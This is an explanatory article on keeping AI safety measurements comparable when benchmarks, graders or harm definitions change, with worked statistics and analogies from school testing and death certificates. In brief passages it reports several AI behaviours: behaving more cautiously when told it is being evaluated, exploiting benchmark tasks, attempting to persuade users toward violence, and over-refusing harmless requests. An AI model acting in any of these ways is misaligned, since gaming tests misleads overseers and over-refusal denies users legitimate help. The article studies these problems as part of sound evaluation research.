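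Comparisons within one table are therefore the safest. The GPT-5.5 card compares four models on the Production Benchmarks. The failure rate on harassment fell 39% under similar conditions, from 29.4% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 17.8% for GPT-5.5, with GPT-5.2 Thinking at 19.0% and GPT-5.4 Thinking at 21.0% in between.

Comparing scores across cards can show much larger apparent changes. On nonviolent crime, o4-mini failed 34.2% of the Production Benchmarks in the August 2025 card, and GPT-5.1 Thinking failed 1.0% in the April 2026 card. Some of this apparent 97% reduction may be real, but the two cards have no model in common that would show how much the test changed. The harder set may also be reaching a ceiling, since three of the four models in the April table scored 1.000 on extremism.

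Even within one table, a model's name may not refer to the version that launched. OpenAI scores earlier models in their latest versions, so the baseline includes any updates since launch. The table understates progress since launch if those updates made the old model safer, and overstates it if they made the model less safe.

*Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the GPT-5 card uses the names of model families, while OpenAI's programming interface offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An auditor who wants to repeat a test therefore cannot tell from the card which dated version produced the published score.

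A table that compares a model only with its immediate predecessor can also miss a gradual decline. The August 2026 card compares GPT-5.6 Sol on the Production Benchmarks with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, and finds no statistically significant difference except on gore and sexual content. If a test has 500 prompts and five successive updates each add one percentage point to the failure rate, the rate could rise from 10% to 15% without any card reporting a significant change, because each increase is only about half its standard error. The total increase is 2.4 times its standard error and would be visible if the table still included the first model.

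### A longer time limit

A change to a test can affect scores even when the questions stay the same. The UK AI Security Institute's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* explains this using MLE-bench, a test in which AI systems enter machine learning competitions. The guide is part of Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests with version labels such as 3-A. The maintainers raise the number when a change could affect scores and advance the letter when it affects only how people run the test.

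In February 2026, MLE-bench moved from version 3-A to 4-B, which raised the time limit per task to six minutes. The guide gives an example in which the score is the share of valid submissions, with GPT-4o scoring 0.909 on version 3 and GPT-5 scoring 0.955 on version 4. These scores are illustrative and are not evidence about either model.

| | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.909 | 0.920 |
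| GPT-5 | 0.940 | 0.955 |

GPT-5 appears to be 4.6 percentage points better when the two models' scores come from different versions of the test, but 3.1 or 3.5 points better when both models take the same version. The longer time limit would therefore account for between a quarter and a third of the apparent improvement. The example's standard errors range from 4.4 to 7 percentage points, so none of these gaps would be distinguishable from chance. On a test of whether an AI agent completes harmful tasks, a longer time limit could just as easily make a newer model look more dangerous.

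Public leaderboards can change in several ways at once. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often they make things up when summarising documents, enlarged its test from 1,000 articles to more than 7,700 and slightly changed the prompt. Comparing one model's rate on the old test with another's on the new one would therefore reflect these changes as well as any difference between the models.

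### One model, two time horizons

METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities of AI systems, has published old and new results for the same models. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model would complete half of the time. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The time horizon measures capability, not harm, but revising a test can distort a safety trend in the same way.

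METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the estimate to 320 minutes. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, in most cases because a description was confusing, the scoring contained errors or models could easily exploit the task. It had also switched to different testing software.

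| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | down 35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | down 57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | up 29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | up 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | up 11% |

The trend became steeper because the older models' estimated horizons fell and the newer ones' rose. Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times that of the March 2023 GPT-4 on the old suite and 91 times on the new one. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. The later version of GPT-4 had a clearly longer horizon than the earlier one on the old suite, but almost the same horizon on the new one.

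METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. With the old tasks on the new software, the estimate for Opus 4.5 was 270 minutes, so the software change alone would have lowered it slightly. The uncertainty is much larger than any of these shifts. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes on the old suite and from 170 to 729 on the new one. The greater precision is a good reason to accept a break in the series. METR achieved it partly by increasing the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31.

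The estimates changed again in March 2026, this time because of a statistical error. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The calculation had mistakenly included a penalty that made the curves too flat, which lengthened the horizons of strong models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting the error reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones.

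Results become more sensitive to such choices as models approach the limit of the test. For example, METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper, even though the hypothetical results were strictly better.

The choice of tasks has a similar effect. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and removing them cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. METR suspects that the drop reflects how strongly a few tasks can affect the estimate, rather than leakage. Nearly all of the difference came from a few optimisation problems, and Opus 4.6 also does well on other problems of that kind. Anthropic also told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

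METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) already called the enlarged suite nearly saturated, and since May METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### Tests that age

A test can become outdated even if models never saturate it and nobody finds a fault in it. Tests for hate speech are an example, because people invent new insults and give old words new meanings. In Britain, "gammon" used to mean only ham but has become a political insult. A model that recognises older slurs could pass a fixed test while missing the ones people use now.

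*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 language models that do well on fixed hate-speech tests also cope with changing language. The models had to recognise hate speech, so the study bears more on their use as filters or graders than on what they write. The first experiment scored the models on 3,000 dated Reddit posts, separately for each year from 2017 to 2022. The second used 341 pairs of sentences. The researchers made each pair by replacing one word in a sentence with a recent coinage of the same meaning, so a model should give both sentences the same label.

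Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of the pairs. In the first experiment, most models were worse at recognising hateful posts from later years. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts a model catches with the share of the posts it flags that are hateful, fell from 0.76 on posts from 2017 to 0.60 on posts from 2022.

This decline is weaker evidence of ageing than it appears, because F1 also depends on how common hateful posts are. Their share seems to have fallen from about half in 2017 to 29% in 2022, judging by the scores of one small model that caught none of them. A model that caught 80% of hateful posts and correctly cleared 70% of the others every year would match GPT-4o's scores for 2017, but its F1 score would fall to about 0.63 with the 2022 mix of posts. The changing mix could therefore explain about four-fifths of GPT-4o's decline.

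Di Bonaventura and colleagues also compared the models' rankings in the two experiments with their rankings on four established, fixed tests. If the fixed tests predicted performance on changing language, the rank correlations would be clearly positive. Seven of the eight were negative, ranging from −0.31 to −0.07, and the eighth was 0.19. The researchers conclude that fixed tests are unreliable over time. But all eight 90% confidence intervals include zero, so the results don't show that models that do better on fixed tests do worse on changing language. The fixed tests' average correlation with one another was only 0.36.

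The low correlations may not be due only to time, since the dated posts come from a dataset about online attacks in Singapore and may also differ from the fixed tests in place and subject. A cleaner experiment would give the same models two versions of one test, written to the same rules several years apart. The study is good evidence that a high score on a fixed hate-speech test may not carry over to language outside the test, but it doesn't show how quickly such a test goes out of date.

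## How can results from old and new tests be joined into one series?

Testers can compare models from before and after a change of test in three main ways. They can run the old models on the new test (backfilling), run the new models on the old test (freezing), or use models or items common to both tests to estimate how scores on one convert to scores on the other (linking). Backfilling and freezing measure each model directly. Linking needs fewer runs but relies on assumptions about how a model would have scored on a test it was not run on.

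### Backfilling and freezing

Backfilling means rerunning every earlier model in the series on the revised test and using the new scores in place of the old ones. OpenAI does this on a small scale when it reruns a few earlier models for a new system card's results table. The UK AI Security Institute warns that reruns can be expensive, especially for large datasets and tests of AI agents. A series of ten models needs ten reruns at every revision, and the number grows with each new model.

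Freezing a test requires only one extra run per new model, because the old scores remain valid. But a frozen test keeps its faulty items, and leakage and saturation become more likely the longer it stays in use.

A tester can keep running the old test, unchanged, alongside its replacement. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American schoolchildren, did this when it redesigned its tests in 1984. According to the National Assessment Governing Board, the changes were so large that it was unclear whether the new results were comparable with the old ones. NAEP therefore kept a smaller version of the original design as a separate "Long-Term Trend" assessment.

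Backfilling and freezing can give different answers. In the MLE-bench illustration above, for example, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o depended on the benchmark version. Both answers can be correct because the tasks differ slightly between versions.

### Linking through a shared model

Suppose a developer tests models A and B on an old test, then replaces it and tests B and C on the new one.

| Model | Failure rate, old test | Failure rate, new test |
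|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | Not run |
| B | 4% | 20% |
| C | Not run | 10% |

C fails half as often as B on the new test, so it is probably the safer model, even though the failure rate rises from 4% in B's original report to 10% in C's.

The simplest estimate of C's failure rate on the old test is half of B's, or 2%. This method can give impossible rates when failures are common. Model A fails 2.5 times as often as B on the old test, so if B failed half of a much harder new test, the same reasoning would give A a failure rate of 125%.

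Using odds avoids this problem. The odds of failure are the failure rate divided by the success rate. On the new test they are 1 to 4 for B and 1 to 9 for C, so C's odds are 4/9 of B's. B's odds on the old test are 1 to 24, which gives C

1/24 × 4/9 = 1/54,

or one failure for every 54 successes. C would therefore fail about 1.8% of the old test. Statisticians usually take the natural logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication into addition. On this log-odds scale, B scores −3.18 on the old test and C is 0.81 lower, at −3.99.

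By the same method, A would fail 40% of the new test. C's odds of failure are one-sixth of A's on either test, but its failure rate is 82% lower than A's on the old test and 75% lower on the new one. So anyone who quotes a percentage reduction from a linked series needs to say which test it refers to.

The calculation assumes that the gap between B and C, measured in log-odds, is the same on both tests. This is plausible if the new test is a harder version of the old one and covers the same harms. It would be wrong if C had been trained on prompts like the new ones, or if the new test added a kind of harm that C handles unusually well. The tester could not detect such a problem from the four measured rates and would have to run C on the old test or A on the new one.

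METR ran the same models on its old and new task suites, so its results allow a check of this kind. GPT-5's time horizon was 1.55 times as long on the new suite as on the old one. If METR had rerun only GPT-5 and multiplied the other models' old horizons by that ratio, it would have estimated 448 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.4 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The measured horizons on the new suite were 320 and 3.5 minutes. The error for Opus 4.5 is well within the uncertainty of METR's measurement, but the estimate for GPT-4 is more than twice the measured horizon, so a link is safer for models similar in ability to the one that was rerun.

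Linking also fails when the shared model scores perfectly on one of the tests. GPT-4o, for example, failed none of OpenAI's Standard prompts on violent wrongdoing. Its odds of failure on that set are zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so it cannot link the set to the Production Benchmarks. The tester has to start the new test while models still score differently on the old one.

Sampling error is moderate for a single link. If each rate in the example comes from 1,000 prompts and the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for C's failure rate on the old test is about 1.2% to 2.7%. The uncertainty grows with each change of test. If every link has a standard error of 0.2 in log-odds, the standard error after four links is 0.2 × √4 = 0.4, so the true odds of failure could plausibly be 2.2 times higher or lower than the estimate.

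Errors in the same direction accumulate faster than errors that partly cancel out. Developers tend to tune each model for the tests in use at the time, so a new model may have an advantage over its predecessor on the latest test that it would not have elsewhere. If this exaggerates progress by 0.2 in log-odds at every link, four links exaggerate it by 0.8. The odds of failure would then appear to fall by 55% even if all the models were equally safe.

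A tester can also link the two tests by keeping some old prompts in the new one. This works even if nobody can run the old models any more, as long as their answers to those prompts were saved. But the link would be biased if a new model had trained on leaked copies of the shared prompts. The model would look safer than it is, and the new prompts would look harder than they are, because an apparently very safe model still fails them.

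Even without leaks, a link can fail if it depends on a few shared items. The share of Florida third-graders rated proficient in reading rose and then fell sharply in the 2000s. Reviewers from Buros, an American testing centre, concluded that the most likely cause was the choice of shared items in the 2006 test.

### Item response theory

Item response theory is a more general way of linking, and exam boards use it for tests such as the GRE. It works with individual questions and can combine results from many test-takers and tests at once. In its two-parameter form, applied to safety, the probability that a model responds safely to a prompt is

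P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

- θ (theta) is the model's ability, which here means its tendency to respond safely.
- b is the prompt's difficulty, the ability at which a model responds safely half of the time.
- a is the prompt's discrimination, or how sharply the probability rises as ability passes b.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

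A model with an ability of 1 responds safely 73% of the time to a prompt with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, and a model with an ability of −1 does so 27% of the time. If the prompt's discrimination is 3, the figures are 95% and 5%, so a single response is much stronger evidence of which model is safer.

The log-odds of a safe response are a(θ − b). Subtracting B's log-odds from C's on the same prompt cancels the difficulty b and leaves a(θ_C − θ_B). The worked example treated each test as one large prompt and assumed that both had the same discrimination a. If the new test discriminated twice as strongly as the old one, only half of the log-odds gap between B and C would carry over, and C would fail 2.7% of the old test instead of 1.8%. Comparing the two tests' discrimination requires at least two models that have taken both, and B is the only one in the example.

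A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that together best fit the results. This works even when many results are missing, as long as shared models or items link the tests. Suppose one laboratory gives a test to models A and B, another gives a different test to models C and D, and C and D fail less often. The results fit equally well whether C and D are safer or their test is easier.

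The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so researchers choose them by convention. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, and neither does doubling them all while halving every discrimination. A model with an ability of 2 is not twice as safe as one with an ability of 1, and neither number is a harm rate. To get a harm rate, a researcher has to calculate how often the model would fail on a particular set of prompts.

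### Epoch AI's scale for capability

The largest published linking exercise for AI concerns capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It leaves out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks so that the benchmarks overlap enough. The researchers came from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and Google DeepMind, which funded the work.

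They applied the formula above to whole benchmarks instead of individual questions, because only average scores are published for many benchmarks. To set the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 at high effort scores 2.65.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. By their formula, a year's gain would take a model from 50% to 63% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and from 50% to 90% on one with a slope of 4, so the same progress can look slow on one benchmark and very fast on another. A linked scale can also cover a longer period than any single benchmark, since GPT-2 would score zero on the hardest tests and recent models would get nearly everything right on the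 easiest.

As a check, the researchers compared their scores with METR's time horizons. A line fitted to about 60% of the models predicted the logarithm of the time horizon for the rest with an R² of 0.85. This is good evidence that the scale reflects real differences in capability, although both measures lean towards technical tasks.

Their search for changes in the pace of progress was less reliable. They found that the rate roughly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when they ran the same method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

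The single scale also hides differences between models. Claude models did better than it predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in every model's score. Ho and colleagues also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them yet.

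### Is safety one quantity?

Capability tests can be put on one scale fairly well because models that are good at one kind of difficult task tend to be good at others. Models that do well on one safety test may not do well on others. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue that they cannot validate one safety benchmark against another, as they would with capability benchmarks, because safety benchmarks target different harms rather than a single underlying competence.

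Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this on eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts and 192 models. They estimated each model's ability separately on each benchmark, then looked for common factors behind the results of the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three factors explained 77%.

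The three factors are refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, were strongly correlated (0.89). Both correlated negatively (between −0.67 and −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refused more harmful requests therefore tended to refuse more harmless ones. Truthfulness had almost no relation to refusal strictness.

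An average of these benchmarks could rise or fall depending on which ones the developer includes. Suppose a new model simply refuses more requests of every kind, and its score rises by 10 points on both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but falls by 10 on OR-Bench-Hard. The average of the three would rise by about 3 points. If the developer dropped SORRY-Bench as redundant, the average would not change.

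*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), found a different division in a larger collection of 100 models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. It used a version of item response theory that estimates several abilities for each model. Six of the benchmarks test reasoning and ten test safety. Without using these labels, the method found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety.

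Most tests of jailbreaks and harmful requests followed the safety dimension closely, but two of the ten safety benchmarks mainly measured reasoning:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
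| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The correlations with safety are probably negative because the scale's direction, like its zero, is arbitrary, so only their size matters here. BBQ's questions about stereotypes require a model to keep track of who did what, which better reasoners do more accurately. On WMDP, a lack of dangerous knowledge is the desired result, so more capable models score worse. As models became better at reasoning, including BBQ in a safety index would tend to raise it and including WMDP would tend to lower it, even if the models' willingness to cause harm stayed the same.

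The two studies disagree about the number of dimensions partly because they used different tests. Ai2 included no general test of truthfulness, so its analysis could hardly have found a separate factor for it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no reasoning benchmarks, and some of their statistical criteria favoured two factors over three. The number of factors is therefore uncertain, but a single safety score fits their data poorly by every criterion they used. Separate series for refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones and telling the truth would be easier to interpret than one overall index.

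Both studies also suggest a cheaper way to backfill. For three of the benchmarks, about ten prompts chosen to suit each model ranked the models almost as the full benchmark did, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, and cut the cost of running those benchmarks by 97 to 99%. Ai2 found that a tenth of the questions usually gave nearly the same results for the models' abilities as the full set. But ten prompts are too few to establish how often a rare failure occurs, and prompts that separate today's models may not separate future ones. The models in Ai2's study all date from March 2025 or earlier. Ho and colleagues used their scale to publish a trend in capability over time, but neither study does this for safety.

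Item response theory doesn't solve evaluation awareness either. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When a model became more cautious only on some prompts, its answers formed an unusual pattern, and the method flagged more than 90% of these cases. When a model became more cautious on every prompt, the method flagged only 35%, because its answers looked like those of a safer model. Comparing the model with its own earlier results caught 84% of these cases, but a newly released model has no earlier results. If newer models recognise tests more often and behave better in them, a linked series will therefore tend to record the difference as progress.

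### The 1986 reading anomaly

Shared questions don't guarantee a valid link between tests, because the conditions under which they are asked can change. Between 1984 and 1986, NAEP's reading scores appeared to fall steeply among 9- and 17-year-olds, while 13-year-olds improved slightly. The results were so implausible that NAEP delayed publishing them by more than five months. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control as the cause. Changes in how NAEP had run the test remained a possible cause, but the existing data were not enough to estimate their effect.

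A panel of 15 experts appointed by the US Education Department looked for other causes. As Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design*, the panel found that children had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and had to answer more background questions. Most members thought such changes had lowered the scores of weaker readers in particular. They also suspected the 1984 baseline was unusually high, because stricter graduation rules might have led more struggling 17-year-olds to leave school before the test.

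One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, disagreed. She argued that the fall was real and reflected changes in teaching, including a move away from phonics. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula do not change fast enough to explain such a large fall in two years.

NAEP tested children again in 1988 to help settle the question, and Zwick, Beaton and colleagues published the analysis in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). They concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and returned to its 1984 level by 1988, according to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990). Most of the apparent collapse probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. Their report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure."

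In item response theory terms, the questions were the same but their difficulty had changed. An item response model cannot detect this if every shared question becomes harder at once, so its estimates of the children's ability fall instead. The same thing could happen with an AI test if the tester kept the old prompts but changed the instructions before them, the length of the conversation or the tools available to the AI model. Zwick and colleagues also recommended that NAEP use new questions to measure long-term trends only after including them in two consecutive assessments. An AI developer could run new prompts alongside the old ones for at least one generation of models before relying on the new ones.

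### Death certificates coded twice

Health statisticians have a different solution for a change in scoring rules. They assign a cause to each death using the International Classification of Diseases, and a new edition can move deaths from one cause to another. To measure the effect, they classify the same death certificates under both editions. For each cause, they divide the number of deaths under the new edition by the number under the old one, which gives a comparability ratio.

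The United States adopted the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases in 1999, and its National Center for Health Statistics classified death certificates from 1996 under both the ninth and tenth editions. The number of deaths assigned to influenza and pneumonia under the tenth edition was about 0.7 times the number under the ninth. Recorded deaths from these diseases would therefore have fallen by about 30% in 1999 even if the actual number of deaths had not changed. Multiplying the 1998 figure by 0.7 makes the two years comparable.

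Both counts use the same certificates, so a change in the population cannot explain the difference between them. Similarly, an AI tester who has kept old transcripts can score them under both sets of rules without running the old model again. But a ratio calculated from one model's failures may not apply to another's. If the new rules exclude a kind of mistake that accounted for half of the old model's failures but hardly any of the new one's, applying the old model's ratio of 0.5 to the new model would make it look almost twice as safe as it is.

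### Withdrawn and silently changed models

Backfilling requires access to old models, but developers withdraw them, sometimes within months. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, ran into this problem while developing the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE). The test measures how often a model tries to persuade a simulated user of given claims, including claims that the user should commit violence. During development, Google twice changed the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available through its cloud service and phased out the earlier ones.

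Kowal and colleagues had results for preview versions from 25 March and 6 May 2025, but only on an older list of APE topics. They had revised the list by the time they tested the June release in August, so they ran that release on the older list as well, which is a small example of freezing. They report that the difference between the lists was negligible.

The three versions behaved very differently. The May version attempted persuasion very often on the most extreme topics. In the categories of physical violence and sexual assault of minors, the June release made such attempts about 50 percentage points less often. Kowal and colleagues had reported the earlier results to Google and believe that this contributed to the improvement. A later study that used "Gemini 2.5 Pro" as its baseline could find a large improvement or almost none, depending on which version it used. If the March and May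 versions are no longer available, nobody can run them on a future edition of APE. The June release could still link the two editions if someone runs it on both before it also becomes unavailable.

Losing an old model can also make the test itself impossible to repeat. APE used GPT-4o as the simulated user. When GPT-4o was also the model being tested, replacing the simulated user with Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered GPT-4o's refusals to persuade on the most harmful topics from 28% to 19%. A future tester who had to make the same replacement would see about a third fewer refusals from an unchanged model.

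A model can also change while its name stays the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent one service the same TruthfulQA questions two months apart, and the scored results differed on 33.6% of them. They expected 2.0% from ordinary variation and concluded that the model's behaviour had changed. This comparison overstates the evidence, because repeated results from the same service, scored by the same method, differed on a median of 25% of the questions across the services in their study. On another benchmark with a more stable grader, the median was 2.8%, so this check works much better with some tests than with others.

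Models with openly published weights are more dependable links because developers cannot withdraw copies that others have already downloaded. A tester could run its own copies of the same few open models on every edition of a test. Copies hosted by other companies are less suitable because those companies may compress the models or change the software around them. Open models may also differ from the closed models whose scores the tester wants to link, so it is less certain that the gap between open and closed models' scores is the same on both tests.

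## What happens when the grader or the definition of harm changes?

Changing the grader can change the measured harm rate even when the models and prompts stay the same. Every grader misses some harmful responses and flags some harmless ones, and the measured rate depends on how often it makes each error. The rate also depends on the definition of harm the grader applies.

### How a grader's errors affect the measured rate

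Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that a grader flags. Specificity is the share of harmless responses that it correctly leaves unflagged. If π is the true harm rate, the share of responses that the grader flags is

apparent rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π).

The first term is the harmful responses that the grader catches, and the second is false alarms. Suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's responses are harmful, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. The apparent rate is then 0.19%, almost twice the true rate. The table shows what happens per million responses if the model or the grader improves.

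| | Harmful responses | Caught | False alarms | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 0.190% |
| The model causes half as much harm | 500 | 450 | 1,000 | 0.145% (down 24%) |
| The grader's specificity rises to 99.95% | 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 0.140% (down 26%) |

Halving the true rate of harmful responses lowers the apparent rate by only 24%, because the grader's false alarms remain. A tiny improvement in the grader's specificity lowers it by 26% without making anyone safer. Even a model that never gave a harmful response would have an apparent rate of 0.1%, so the largest reduction measurable with this grader is 47%.

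Missed cases distort a comparison less than false alarms do. If specificity were 100%, the apparent rate would always be 90% of the true rate, so halving the true rate would also halve the apparent rate. False alarms matter much less when harm is common. On a challenge set where 10% of responses are harmful, the original grader would show a halving of harm as a fall of 49%. This is an advantage of challenge sets over estimates from production traffic.

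In its October 2025 announcement, OpenAI compares the detection of conversations about suicide or psychosis to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI tolerates some false alarms because a stricter detector would miss too many real cases. If OpenAI made the detector stricter or looser between two reports, the estimated prevalence of distress could change even if users had not.

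### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

π = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (0.1899% − 0.1%) / 0.899 = 0.1%, which is the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to language models used as graders. The tester estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of responses whose correct labels are known, usually because people labeled them.

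For rare harms, the calibration set has to be very large. Suppose the tester in the example checks the grader on 1,000 harmless responses. On average, the grader will wrongly flag one. About 37% of the time it will flag none, and the tester will estimate the grader's specificity at 100% and the true harm rate at 0.21%, about double the actual rate. About 26% of the time it will flag two or more, and the corrected harm rate will be negative. Estimating the false alarm rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100,000 harmless responses.

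Negative rates do occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often language models recommend items that are missing from a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the specificity estimate came from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

Some researchers replace impossible values with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this when it used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. GPT-5.4 correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so the study treats any apparent rate below 3.2% as zero. But with only three errors in 94, the false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. A safety report that followed the same rule could state that a harm had disappeared when its apparent rate had only fallen below the grader's estimated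 false alarm rate.

The correction also fails when the grader flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, a model grader passed an entire batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the apparent rate is zero, the formula gives a true rate of zero or less, whatever the grader's sensitivity.

### Wider and narrower definitions

The broader the definition of harm, the higher the measured rate of harmful responses, even if the grader applies each definition perfectly. This effect can be larger than most improvements between models. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an automated search to find attacks that get past the safeguards of Google's open Gemma models. The original version counted an attack as successful whenever the model did not refuse. The revised version also requires the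 response to contain harmful content, because many responses were relevant to the request but harmless.

Counting every non-refusal as a success had overstated harmful success by a factor of two to three on the model the search had used to develop the attacks, and by a factor of 6 to 16 when Mitra replayed the same attacks on other Gemma models. For copyright requests, the original paper reported a 100% success rate against every model, and the revised paper reports 16 to 34%.

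The size of the overstatement also varies between models. For example, counting non-refusals gives a fall of 51% from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, while counting harmful responses gives a fall of 64%. A reader who took Gemma 3's rate from the original paper and Gemma 4's from the revision would calculate a fall of 82%.

The narrower definition is closer to what most people mean by harm, but it is harder for graders to apply. Mitra had a larger model check 52 responses that the original grader had scored highly. The two graders agreed about refusal in 96% of cases, but the larger one confirmed only 34 of the 46 responses that the original had labelled harmful. Their agreement on harm had a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all the responses in a sample have the same label, as they did here, but the larger model still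 rejected about a quarter of the harmful labels, which is a substantial disagreement.

OpenAI keeps refining its "taxonomies", the detailed guides that define good and bad responses in sensitive conversations. But a model grader may not follow a change in its instructions. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that most model graders kept the same verdict on a large majority of examples after receiving new context. They were more likely to change it on examples with rarer words, about which they probably had weaker prior assumptions. A developer who rewrites a policy therefore needs to check that the grader's verdicts have changed as intended.

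A new scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's HealthBench gives an answer credit for each listed criterion it meets, so longer answers have more chances to score. Starting with the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI adjusted for this by deducting 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adding points at the same rate for shorter answers.

| Model | Mean length (characters) | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
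|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 scores 1.1 points higher than GPT-5 without the length penalty and 6.8 points lower with it. GPT-5.5 scores 5.8 points lower than GPT-5.1 without the penalty and 5.6 points higher with it. Whether health answers improved therefore depends on how much one values the extra length. Much of it may be padding, but some could be a warning the patient needed. OpenAI set the size of the penalty by running several of its own models at different levels of verbosity. It also recalculated the older models' scores and published both versions, so readers can see how much of the change comes from the penalty.

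### Human graders whose standards drift

Human graders can change their standards without intending to. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments with 342 Harvard students. In one, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For some students, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the others, this share fell from 50% in the first 200 trials to 6% from trial 351 onwards. As blue dots became rarer, these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The judgements of the students who saw a constant mix barely changed.

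Warning students that blue dots would become rarer did not remove the effect. Neither did asking them to be consistent or offering $10 to the five most consistent. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, students became less willing to call a dot blue.

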